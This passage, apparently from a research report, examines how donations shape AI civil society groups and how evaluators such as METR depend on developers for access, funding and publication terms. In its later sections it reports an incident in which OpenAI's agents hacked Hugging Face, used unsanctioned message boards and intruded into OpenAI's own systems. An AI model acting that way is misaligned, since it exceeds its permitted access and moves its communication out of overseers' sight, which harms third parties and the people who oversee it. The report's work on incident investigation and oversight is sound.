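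The team then scored how negative each comment was, in case grantees were using the firm's vocabulary to argue against it. They found no systematic link between donations and how closely the firm's and grantee's comments matched in tone, which makes it unlikely that grantees were using similar words to oppose their donors. The method may be too crude to settle the matter, because the list of negative words came from research on company financial filings. The evidence on confrontation is therefore fairly modest. Donations were followed by more comments on the firm's issues and slightly more similar wording, but no measurable change in how closely the tone matched.

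Regulators nevertheless seemed to pay more attention to a firm when one of its recent grantees had also commented. The agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the firm's comment than to comments from firms without such a grantee. Agencies that often name commenters cited the firm about 33% more often. Controlling for the firm's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results. A regulator who does not know about the grant may treat the two connected comments as independent opinions.

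Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. In the "comments-for-sale" account, nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money. In the "facilitation" account, the firm finds nonprofits that already agree with it on the current issue and pays for them to be heard. The second account requires the firm to time its grants very precisely. The team see this as a reason for doubt but accept that their data cannot rule the account out.

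Some of their case studies look more like influence. The leader of a Baptist church in Cleveland had expressed concerns about a plan by the electricity company FirstEnergy, and members of the congregation had marched against it. In 2016 the church received $100,000 from the company's foundation, and the same leader was the lead signatory of a letter supporting the plan. On the five-step scale, this is roughly a move from public criticism to partnership. These cases became public through court filings, journalists and campaigners, who had good reason to look for suspicious donations, so they show that such reversals happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

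Another case shows how selection can turn into influence. The coal company Peabody stopped giving to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, after the branch criticised fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. This was selection, because the branch had not softened its position. But other branches that hear about it have a reason to keep quiet, even if they have never received a grant and only hope for one. A comparison of funded and unfunded groups would miss this effect, because groups in both categories would be holding back.

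*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of charitable giving by large US corporations may be politically motivated. Most corporate giving therefore probably has other purposes, and a corporate grant on its own is weak evidence that the company wanted to buy support.

### Government money and political activity

Research on government money gives less support to the idea that funding keeps groups quiet. In *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004) studied two samples of organisations whose main purpose was not political. One came from a 1998 survey of 1,236 American religious congregations, about 3% of which had government funding for social services. The other was a group of nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul that shrank from 229 organisations in 1980 to 156 in 1994.

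Selection could distort these results in the opposite direction from the invented example. An outward-looking church may both apply for grants and organise marches, so funding and activism would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The researchers therefore controlled for each organisation's community involvement and, where they could in the Minneapolis–St. Paul sample, for whether it had lobbied in the previous period.

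Among congregations with government money, 59% had engaged in at least one of eight political activities, compared with 41% of those without it. After controls, all eight estimates remained positive and four were statistically significant. Funded congregations had about three and a half times the odds of organising or joining a demonstration. In Minneapolis–St. Paul, three of 12 estimates of the effect of earlier government funding on later lobbying were significantly positive, and the other nine could not be distinguished from zero.

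Chaves and colleagues argue that government money gives an organisation reasons to be active, since it has a budget to defend, and that officials who need its services will hesitate to punish it. This hesitation resembles the leverage that Taylor and colleagues described. Chaves and colleagues do not deny that dependence also restrains organisations. Funding can also restrain groups that misunderstand the rules attached to it. In a survey from 2000 that they cite, 68% of nonprofit executives wrongly believed that organisations with government money were not allowed to lobby at all.

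The study's main weakness for this question is that it counted political activity without recording its content. A charity counted as politically active whether it lobbied for a larger grant or attacked the government's welfare policy. The results are good evidence against the claim that government money makes nonprofits withdraw from politics, but they don't show that funded groups criticised the government as freely as unfunded ones.

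The European study *Does government funding depoliticize nongovernmental organizations?* reached the opposite conclusion. It used the European Union's Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their finances, and found that groups that got a larger share of their budget from governments spent substantially less on lobbying. This result goes against much of the earlier work. Besides the study by Chaves and colleagues, the paper lists four others, published between 2007 and 2013, that had suggested government funding can encourage political activity.

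The two findings may be partly compatible. Government funding could lead a group to spend less on lobbying without stopping, and the American study mostly recorded whether an organisation lobbied, not how much. Chaves and colleagues argued that a general drop in lobbying should have led some organisations to stop entirely, which they would have noticed. This argument is partly convincing, but a large group could halve its lobbying budget and still answer yes when asked whether it lobbied.

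### Whether patrons tame movements or follow them

Jenkins and Eckert (1986) combined newspaper records of protest with funding data to find out whether wealthy patrons had started the American civil rights movement, and whether they later tamed it. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides that summarises the research, mobilisation came before outside funding, so the patrons were responding to a movement that already existed.

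Funders gave mainly to the more moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and gave less after 1973, once disruption had subsided. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money "channeled" organisations in more moderate directions. Yet some funders knowingly supported militant groups, apparently without meaning to tame them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its more militant "Black power" agenda. This history clearly shows that funders favoured moderate groups. It is harder to judge whether their grants made groups more moderate, since organisations often become more moderate as a wave of protest fades, with or without grants.

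Haines (1984), whose work the same slides describe, found that funding for moderate Black organisations rose between 1950 and 1970. He attributed the increase to militancy by radical groups, which made the moderates more attractive to donors. If he is right, a group's funding depends partly on what other groups do. A researcher who looked only at the moderates would see mild organisations with growing budgets and might conclude that the money had made them mild, when donors had actually chosen those groups, and timed their grants, in response to other groups' protests.

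Later work has looked at foreign donors. McKie (2019) set out to confirm in Tanzania what studies of other regions had found, that outside funding is linked to the decline of social movements, and focused on government aid agencies. But a movement can decline without its tone becoming milder, for example if groups close when their grants end.

### Goals, and the choice between lobbying and going public

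Political scientists have often studied groups' goals by asking whether they lobby officials directly (inside lobbying) or appeal to the public through the media and demonstrations. Dür and Mateo (2013), in *Gaining access or going public?*, examined this choice among interest groups in five European countries. Junk and Rasmussen, who studied 1,410 lobbyists in five European countries, hypothesized that groups that depend more on their members aim more of their activity at the public. One plausible reason is that members want to see what their fees pay for. If the hypothesis is right, an actors' union should be more vocal in public about AI than a policy institute with one large donor, even if both have the same complaint.

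The type of group is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Beyers (2004) compared two explanations of European associations' tactics, one based on the kind of interest they represent and the other on the institutions they deal with. Institutional conditions significantly affected whether and how associations combined public campaigns with inside lobbying. A group that usually lobbies quietly may therefore go public where officials offer it no hearing.

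These strategies are also a poor substitute for the confrontation scale. A group that privately persuades legislators to pass a liability law is using an inside strategy, but if a developer opposes the law, the group is at step 4 towards that developer. A group that runs a joint advertising campaign with a developer is going public but is at step 1. A survey finding that unions went public more often than charities would therefore not show that unions were more hostile to companies.

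Chaves and colleagues compare goals more directly, though still in a limited way, because they recorded whom each nonprofit in Minneapolis–St. Paul served. After controls, organisations that served clients or the general public were not significantly more or less likely to lobby than those that served their members in any of the four periods. Organisations with mixed beneficiaries did differ significantly in their likelihood of lobbying, but only in 1988. This is weak evidence that goals don't matter, because with fewer than 200 organisations in each period, the estimates were imprecise and the study could easily have missed a large difference.

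### Technology companies' money in AI research

The largest study of corporate money in AI concerns scientific papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas identified company funding mainly from the papers' acknowledgements. The share of papers with such funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

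Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the papers with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Papers with company funding also tended to cite one another. These findings don't measure the papers' stance, because a heavily cited paper may praise a company's products, expose their faults or do neither.

Either explanation could account for the citation gap. A grant may pay for computing power that makes a better paper possible, which would be a harmless kind of influence, or companies may choose researchers who were already prominent. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. This measures how common the ties are, but not whether those authors were gentler with the companies.

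Studies in other industries have compared the conclusions of scientists with and without industry funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, but point out that this pattern could arise without any scientist changing their mind. To tell whether an AI company's funding changes authors' views or goes to authors who already agree with the company, researchers could code what each author's papers argue about the company's conduct and compare those written before and after the author's first grant from it. They could use citations separately to measure how far company money amplifies the views it supports.

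### Which findings carry over to AI groups

The warning about selection is the safest lesson to apply to AI groups, because selection biases comparisons in the same way in any field. *Hall of Mirrors* compared each pair with itself, and nearly nine-tenths of the apparent effect disappeared. There is no reason to expect a simple comparison of funded and unfunded AI groups to be more trustworthy, particularly when a firm can read a group's views on its website before deciding on a grant.

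That study also found a stronger link between donations and shared comments in industries where a few firms took most of the revenue, and frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers. However, donations seemed to have less effect on whether research and policy organisations commented, and many AI groups are of that kind. This second result was marginally significant at best, so it is too weak to show that expert institutes resist pressure.

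The study also covered only grants from corporate foundations to charities, because it could not trace direct gifts from companies or large gifts from executives. A dataset built in the same way would omit Anthropic's donation to Public First Action, which came from the company itself. Bertrand and colleagues suspected that firms would use less visible channels when they most wanted to hide their influence. If so, the study's figures may understate that influence.

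The encouraging results on government funding apply poorly to money from developers. A charity that depends on public money has a reason to enter politics, because politicians decide its budget. A group that wants a larger grant from a developer would more naturally ask in private, and attacking the company would hardly help. The idea of mutual dependence could apply better, since a developer may also need a respected evaluator.

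The level of dependence matters as well. No congregation in the American survey got more than 27% of its income from government, and only seven got more than 10%. An AI group that relies on one donor for most of its budget is well outside that range. The Minneapolis–St. Paul sample included some heavily dependent organisations. The researchers found no consistent sign that the effect changed as dependence rose, but acknowledged that they may have had too few heavily dependent organisations to tell.

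The civil rights research suggests checking whether protests in AI come first and grants to moderate groups follow. If a blockade at a developer's office leads donors to support evaluators and policy institutes, funding and moderation will increase together in the parts of the field that receive the grants. Researchers would need the dates of both protests and grants to avoid mistaking this pattern for evidence that funding makes groups more moderate.

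When a few funders support much of a field, a change in one foundation's priorities may lead dozens of groups to change course in the same year. A researcher who treats them as dozens of separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. The groups without the foundation's money may also be unusual, and so a poor comparison, because they refused it or because the foundation thought them too extreme.

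There are also few AI groups. A simple comparison would need about 4,200 unrelated comments from funded groups and as many from unfunded ones to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in *Hall of Mirrors*, which was 6.1% of a standard deviation. With 50 groups on each side, the effect would have to be about nine times as large to have the same chance of being detected. A survey of 100 AI groups that found no difference between funded and unfunded ones would therefore be poor evidence that money has no influence.

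## Who pays the groups: evidence from filings and grant records

A researcher comparing a group's conduct before and after a grant has to know who gave the money, how much and when. For American AI groups, this evidence is scattered across tax returns, election filings, funders' announcements and company documents, each of which leaves out something important.

### What the records leave out

Tax returns arrive late, and those of a 501(c)(4) can reveal very little. In a typical case from outside AI, a group allied with Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, reported its 2025 income only in November 2026, according to WKMS's *As he eyes presidential run, Beshear’s dark money group reports $892K haul* (2026). Its return listed 38 contributions of $5,000 to $100,000, with "N/A" in place of each donor's name. Reporters identified a few donors from other paperwork, such as the tax return of the nonprofit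 Everytown for Gun Safety, which listed a $100,000 gift to the group. This method doesn't work for private individuals, because their tax returns are confidential. On the same timetable, gifts that an AI advocacy group received in early 2026 may not appear in any return until late 2027.

Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission. But if a donor is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the filing names only the nonprofit, not its donors.

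| Record | What it usually shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| A funder's own list of grants | Recipients and amounts | Rejected applicants and unpublished grants |
| A private foundation's tax return | Grants and total assets | Which private companies it partly owns |
| A 501(c)(4)'s tax return | The size of each large gift | Donors' names |
| A super PAC's election filing | Each direct donor | The people behind a donor that is itself a nonprofit |
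| A company's prospectus | Shares set aside to match staff donations | Which employees give, and to whom |

### Foundations and individual donors

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. It recommends grants mainly on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects the total for 2026 to exceed $1 billion, and it committed $352 million in August alone. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from AI in all the years up to then. The two sets of figures may not cover the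 same work. The recent figures may also omit some grants for policy and advocacy, which is the work most likely to bring a group into conflict with a developer.

A few grants account for much of the growth. The largest, $160 million, funds Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. The funder encourages grantees to propose bigger plans and helps create organisations it thinks should exist. An organisation that a funder helped create has no earlier period without that money, so nobody can compare its conduct before and after the grant.

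Other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, according to a staff member. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, so large private donors do not necessarily favour measures that developers would welcome.

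Some individuals fund groups directly. Matsakis found that the co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation was its only funder. Matsakis also found that the first donors to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute were anonymous people in technology and finance. Many of the largest donors also profit from AI. Reid Hoffman, for example, who appears in Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026), invests in AI and oversees the $1 billion Aphorism Foundation.

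Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any impression of a conflict of interest. Forbes estimated the stake's value at $500 million that November. Neither the couple nor their foundation, Good Ventures, owns part of OpenAI.

The stake has probably grown a great deal in value. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a later Forbes estimate that the stake is at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's November 2026 flotation, 0.8% would be worth $12 billion, more than the $10.1 billion in total assets that Good Ventures reported on its latest available return. The actual holding may be much smaller, since 0.8% is an upper limit and the nonprofit may have sold shares.

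Protos reported a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Anthropic's rising value helps, through Moskovitz's philanthropy, to fund METR, which assesses Anthropic's models. Protos did not check the claim, and public filings cannot confirm or refute it. Good Ventures' return names hundreds of publicly traded companies but groups private investments under general headings, so Anthropic would not appear by name even if the foundation held its shares. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient.

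The couple no longer profits personally from the shares they moved, but the nonprofit that holds them still has more to give away when Anthropic's share price rises. One critical report by a small grantee would hardly affect the price of such a large company, but a successful campaign to halt AI development would. The holding therefore gives more reason to wonder which groups receive grants than whether an evaluator softens a finding.

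### Two rival political networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, opposes rules that it thinks would unduly constrain or delay AI development. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million. The main committee had received $75.98 million by mid-October 2026, according to election filings summarised in Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. If all of these gifts went to that committee, they made up nearly all of its income. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

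Headline totals for such networks can be misleading. In February, Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its associates had raised $125 million, but this figure was for commitments. The Brockmans later backed out of a pledge to give a further $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited by Reuters. Adding up the committees' accounts would also count some money twice, since $47 million of the $52.16 million the main committee paid out went to other committees.

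Public First Action campaigns for stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In April, Anthropic was still the group's only publicly disclosed donor, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic had barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections, and that neither disclosed this until a reporter asked. Journalists had widely assumed that the gift would pay for election advertising. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* adds that the company's money may not be used to support or oppose any federal, state or local candidate.

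Because of the restriction on Anthropic's gift, none of the at least $5.5 million that Public First Action had passed to super PACs could have come from it. Transformer concluded that donors whom the group would not name had given that much. A restricted gift can still help a group's election work by paying for public education that the group would have funded anyway, which leaves more of its other income for elections.

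Direct gifts to the linked super PACs are easier to trace. By April these committees had named six individual donors, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000. Baeza Garcia (2026) later reported a personal gift from Dario Amodei in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Other Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times.

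The two networks spent a combined $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to a count from election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI and who lost his primary.

Leading the Future discloses its donors more fully than Public First Action, a safety group that campaigns for transparency. Transformer criticised Public First Action for this, even though Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. However, Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that does not name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes more than $30 million in payments, made through newly created Delaware companies, that a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. A dataset of named donors would still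 tend to make the more open network look more dependent on industry, simply because more of its money is visible.

It is debatable whether either network belongs to civil society. The Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders in a single industry effort. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), published by the center, puts their combined giving to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms at more than $180 million.

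Leading the Future does not meet the definition used here, which requires a group to stand outside the market. Andreessen Horowitz launched it, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, and people with a stake in the industry provide most of its money. Its backers may sincerely believe that light regulation benefits everyone, but that would not distinguish it from a trade association, whose members may believe the same.

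Public First Action is a harder case. Two former members of Congress from opposite parties, Chris Stewart and Brad Carson, launched it. It has donors besides Anthropic, and it wants rules that would bind Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it listed priorities it shared with the group, such as model transparency and chip export controls, and stressed that these would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. This does not show that the gift was disinterested, because a rule can bind a company and still hurt its rivals more.

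The safest approach is to count Public First Action as civil society and repeat any analysis without it. Its financial tie to Anthropic scores 2 because losing gifts of this size would probably end a main part of its work. Its ties to other developers are "unknown". Anthropic may have funded the group because they already agreed, rather than the funding having changed the group's views.

### Money from developers' staff

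Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for outside audits of the most capable models. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, the AI Underwriting Company, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

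Brundage described the employees as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, since an engineer who distrusts an employer's safety claims has good reason to pay for someone to check them, but the same engineer may also own shares that a damning audit would devalue. The AI Underwriting Company could have a different interest, because Brundage expects insurers to start demanding audits. Outsiders can't tell whether AVERI relies on any of these donors without knowing the size of each gift. Gifts from a firm's staff are best listed separately from gifts by the firm, because an employee can support a group that the employer dislikes.

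Groups differ in what funding they accept. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* found in March 2026 that Epoch AI, unlike METR, accepted money from large AI developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no conflict-of-interest policies on gifts from developers' employees. The lack of a policy does not show that a group has taken such gifts.

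Anthropic's staff are potentially the most important of these donors. Well before the flotation, all seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). The company also matched employees' donations, giving three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. Anthropic says that roughly half its employees take part in matching (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

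More than 60 current and former employees have separately promised at least 10% of their income to charity, according to a Financial Times count cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

Political gifts are the best-documented donations because election law requires campaigns to name their donors. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Bores, according to Transformer's tracker. Charities do not have to publish their donors' names, so there is no equivalent list of the AI groups that employees have supported.

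Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of how much the company and its employees might give to charity. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, summarising a TechCrunch report, says the company reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the match would be worth about $53 billion. Both amounts depend on the share price and on employees keeping their pledges.

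The flotation on 19 November made these pledges more valuable, but little of the money is available yet. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the founders' pledges at $112 billion at the offer price, up from Transformer's estimate of $37.8 billion in March. The increase came mainly from Anthropic's higher valuation, as the founders had not pledged a larger share of their wealth. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders can revoke their pledges.

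The dates of gifts will be hard to establish. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, which let donors give assets to a charity and recommend grants from them later. An employee can recommend a grant to an AI group several years after giving shares to such a fund. The group's accounts may name only the charity that runs the fund, without showing that the money came from Anthropic stock.

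Anthropic has separately promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $80 billion at the $95 share price that UA.News uses. According to Olson, the company will own the fund as a limited liability company and will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. Limited liability companies generally don't have to publish a yearly list of their grants, as private foundations do. A grant from the fund to an AI watchdog would count as a financial tie to Anthropic itself. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million for work on AI's effects on employment, and much of its later money may go to causes unrelated to overseeing developers.

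Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do such reviews. The people involved are also closely connected. Karnofsky, for example, co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders.

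### One agenda, or freedom from the firms?

Lucy Bernholz and Brenna Blake built a database at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab to study connections among AI civil society groups. In *AI Civil Society Database*, they hypothesise that a small, closely connected set of people stands behind hundreds of new organisations for "trustworthy" or "safe" AI. They also hypothesise that the field contains an unusually large number of "hybrids", organisations with different names and legal forms that share founders, funders or employees.

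Most of the database's entries were collected between July and November 2023 from the websites of organisations and funders and from news articles, and the database is still being updated. It covers organisations that say they develop or research tools to make AI safe, responsible, trustworthy or ethical. That criterion would leave out many unions and protest groups, so the database suits a study of the safety and ethics field better than a comparison of all the groups that confront developers.

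Testing the first hypothesis would also require separating different kinds of connection. If one foundation funds 100 groups and a researcher links every pair with a common funder, that foundation alone creates 4,950 links, even if no two of the groups have ever spoken. Shared founders or board members are better evidence of coordination. Testing the second hypothesis would require a comparison with another field, because organisations working on climate change or global health may share people and donors just as often.

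Critics think concentrated funding gives the field a single agenda. Matsakis argued in 2023 that Washington's new AI think tanks disagreed on details but belonged to one tradition, chiefly concerned with AI displacing humans as the most powerful entities on Earth. The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient has conceded that it holds a large share of the field's philanthropic money and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

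In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) makes a different criticism, that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A crash in AI stocks could then reduce watchdogs' budgets just when the companies had most reason to cut safety spending.

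Funders and grantees answer that philanthropy lets groups work without the companies' money. METR can turn down payment from developers because it has other support. Redwood had the backing of a large foundation when its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face. That example is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had brought in the investigators, so Redwood still relied on the company for access.

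Both accounts can be true of the same group. Its staff may feel free to criticise any developer and still neglect subjects that their main funder considers unimportant, such as workplace surveillance. If concentrated funding narrows the agenda, groups that share a funder are likely to neglect the same subjects, even when they disagree about particular companies. If it protects independence, these groups are likely to criticise developers more readily than groups with similar beliefs that take the developers' money.

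Grant records list only successful applicants, so they cannot establish on their own whether a funder avoids confrontational groups. Coefficient Giving says that it turns down many proposals, including good ones, so it could have rejected PauseAI US because of the group's hostility to developers, the group's quality as an organisation or Coefficient's other priorities. A list of applications that Coefficient narrowly rejected would help, because a researcher could compare those groups with similar ones that narrowly succeeded and see whether the more confrontational groups fared worse.

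## Evaluators that depend on developers for access

The terms of individual evaluations show an evaluator's dependence on developers for access, which grant records don't capture. METR has published the terms of many of its evaluations.

### From invitation to publication

Developers usually initiate evaluations of their unreleased models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that developers either volunteer for outside evaluations or commission and pay for them, and that they control the terms in both cases. A developer can therefore choose an evaluator it expects to be fair or one it expects to be lenient, and outsiders will struggle to tell which it chose. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early evaluations as informal pilots and said it had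 no formal commitments from developers to give it access. A company that disliked the results could have stopped inviting METR.

The two sides then agree on what the evaluator may investigate. On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions in scope. Six were close to questions METR had proposed publicly the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

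OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. Such a limit can leave out facts that would embarrass the company more, even if the evaluator answers every agreed question accurately. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked only about 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. On either account, the investigation excluded the first weeks of agents using unsanctioned message boards, starting in May, and their further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

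Confidentiality rules limit who may know about an evaluation, even within the organization conducting it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules make developers more willing to share information, but they also leave fewer colleagues who can challenge a conclusion and make it hard for outsiders to count unpublished evaluations.

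The quality of access varies. For its pilot assessment in February and March 2026, METR could use the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. In the Hugging Face investigation, it had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. *Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits by four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The paper treats the top two levels as not yet feasible, so today's evaluators have to trust some of what they are given without being able to verify it.

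An evaluator with little time has to hedge more, so a report can be mild because its writers had too little time to be sure. Some evaluators have had no access before a model's release, while others have had more than 20 working days. OpenAI first planned to host METR's team of three for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The extra days improved the findings. Until the third visit, for example, the team thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage in a project, when it was an agent's name.

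Developers often review a draft before publication. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from one METR report except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. After further comments from OpenAI, METR also edited the structure, emphasis and tone. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, gave a similar assurance about METR's earlier report on GPT-5. Sato considered company review reasonable in that case because METR had not meant the report to serve as robust formal oversight.

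The four companies in the 2026 pilot had no right to approve METR's public report, though they received a draft a week ahead. They could leave unannounced at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information, so a developer with alarming results could have withdrawn without readers knowing.

Evaluators and developers also have to agree on who pays. METR charged OpenAI nothing for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast METR could run them, which helped METR analyse a large amount of text in six days.

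### Paid and unpaid evaluators

The donations that let METR refuse fees came to $13.6 million in 2024. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Commitments can cover several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but METR is clearly in less danger of running out of money. Its need for access has not fallen, and it may come to depend on developers more, because it plans to spend part of the money on evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents, and much of that work requires access to developers' internal systems.

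METR also competes with developers for staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains that judging developers' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for those developers. Donations can pay for competitive salaries, but evaluators may still see developers as possible future employers.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their users or developers, takes a different view of fees. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price because it wants evaluation to resemble larger, established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

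Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had raised money from investors to build tools for monitoring AI agents, and it planned to first approach companies at the frontier of building or using agents. Its customers could include developers whose models it evaluates. Apollo's published conflict policy, which predates the change, covers grants and investments from such companies but does not mention product sales. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the company's mission first. It will reserve a second such seat if the board grows to six. Apollo no longer counts as civil society under the definition used here, but it remains a useful comparison with METR.

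Accenture, a large consulting firm, is a more conventional commercial evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with it to create a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture could lose one developer's fees without much trouble, but the new practice might not survive losing its founding partner. Its evaluators would then have more to fear from losing Anthropic than the firm as a whole would, so researchers should measure dependence for both the practice and the firm.

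### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to the company's systems. He wrote that the evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training, in a post reproduced in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that OpenAI would "do the same", according to a Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva carried as *We must slow the pace*.

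Embedded evaluators usually work in a developer's offices, with access similar to that of its own safety staff. Before the pledges, evaluators had worked this way only briefly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two cases: the six days at OpenAI and an earlier exercise in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents.

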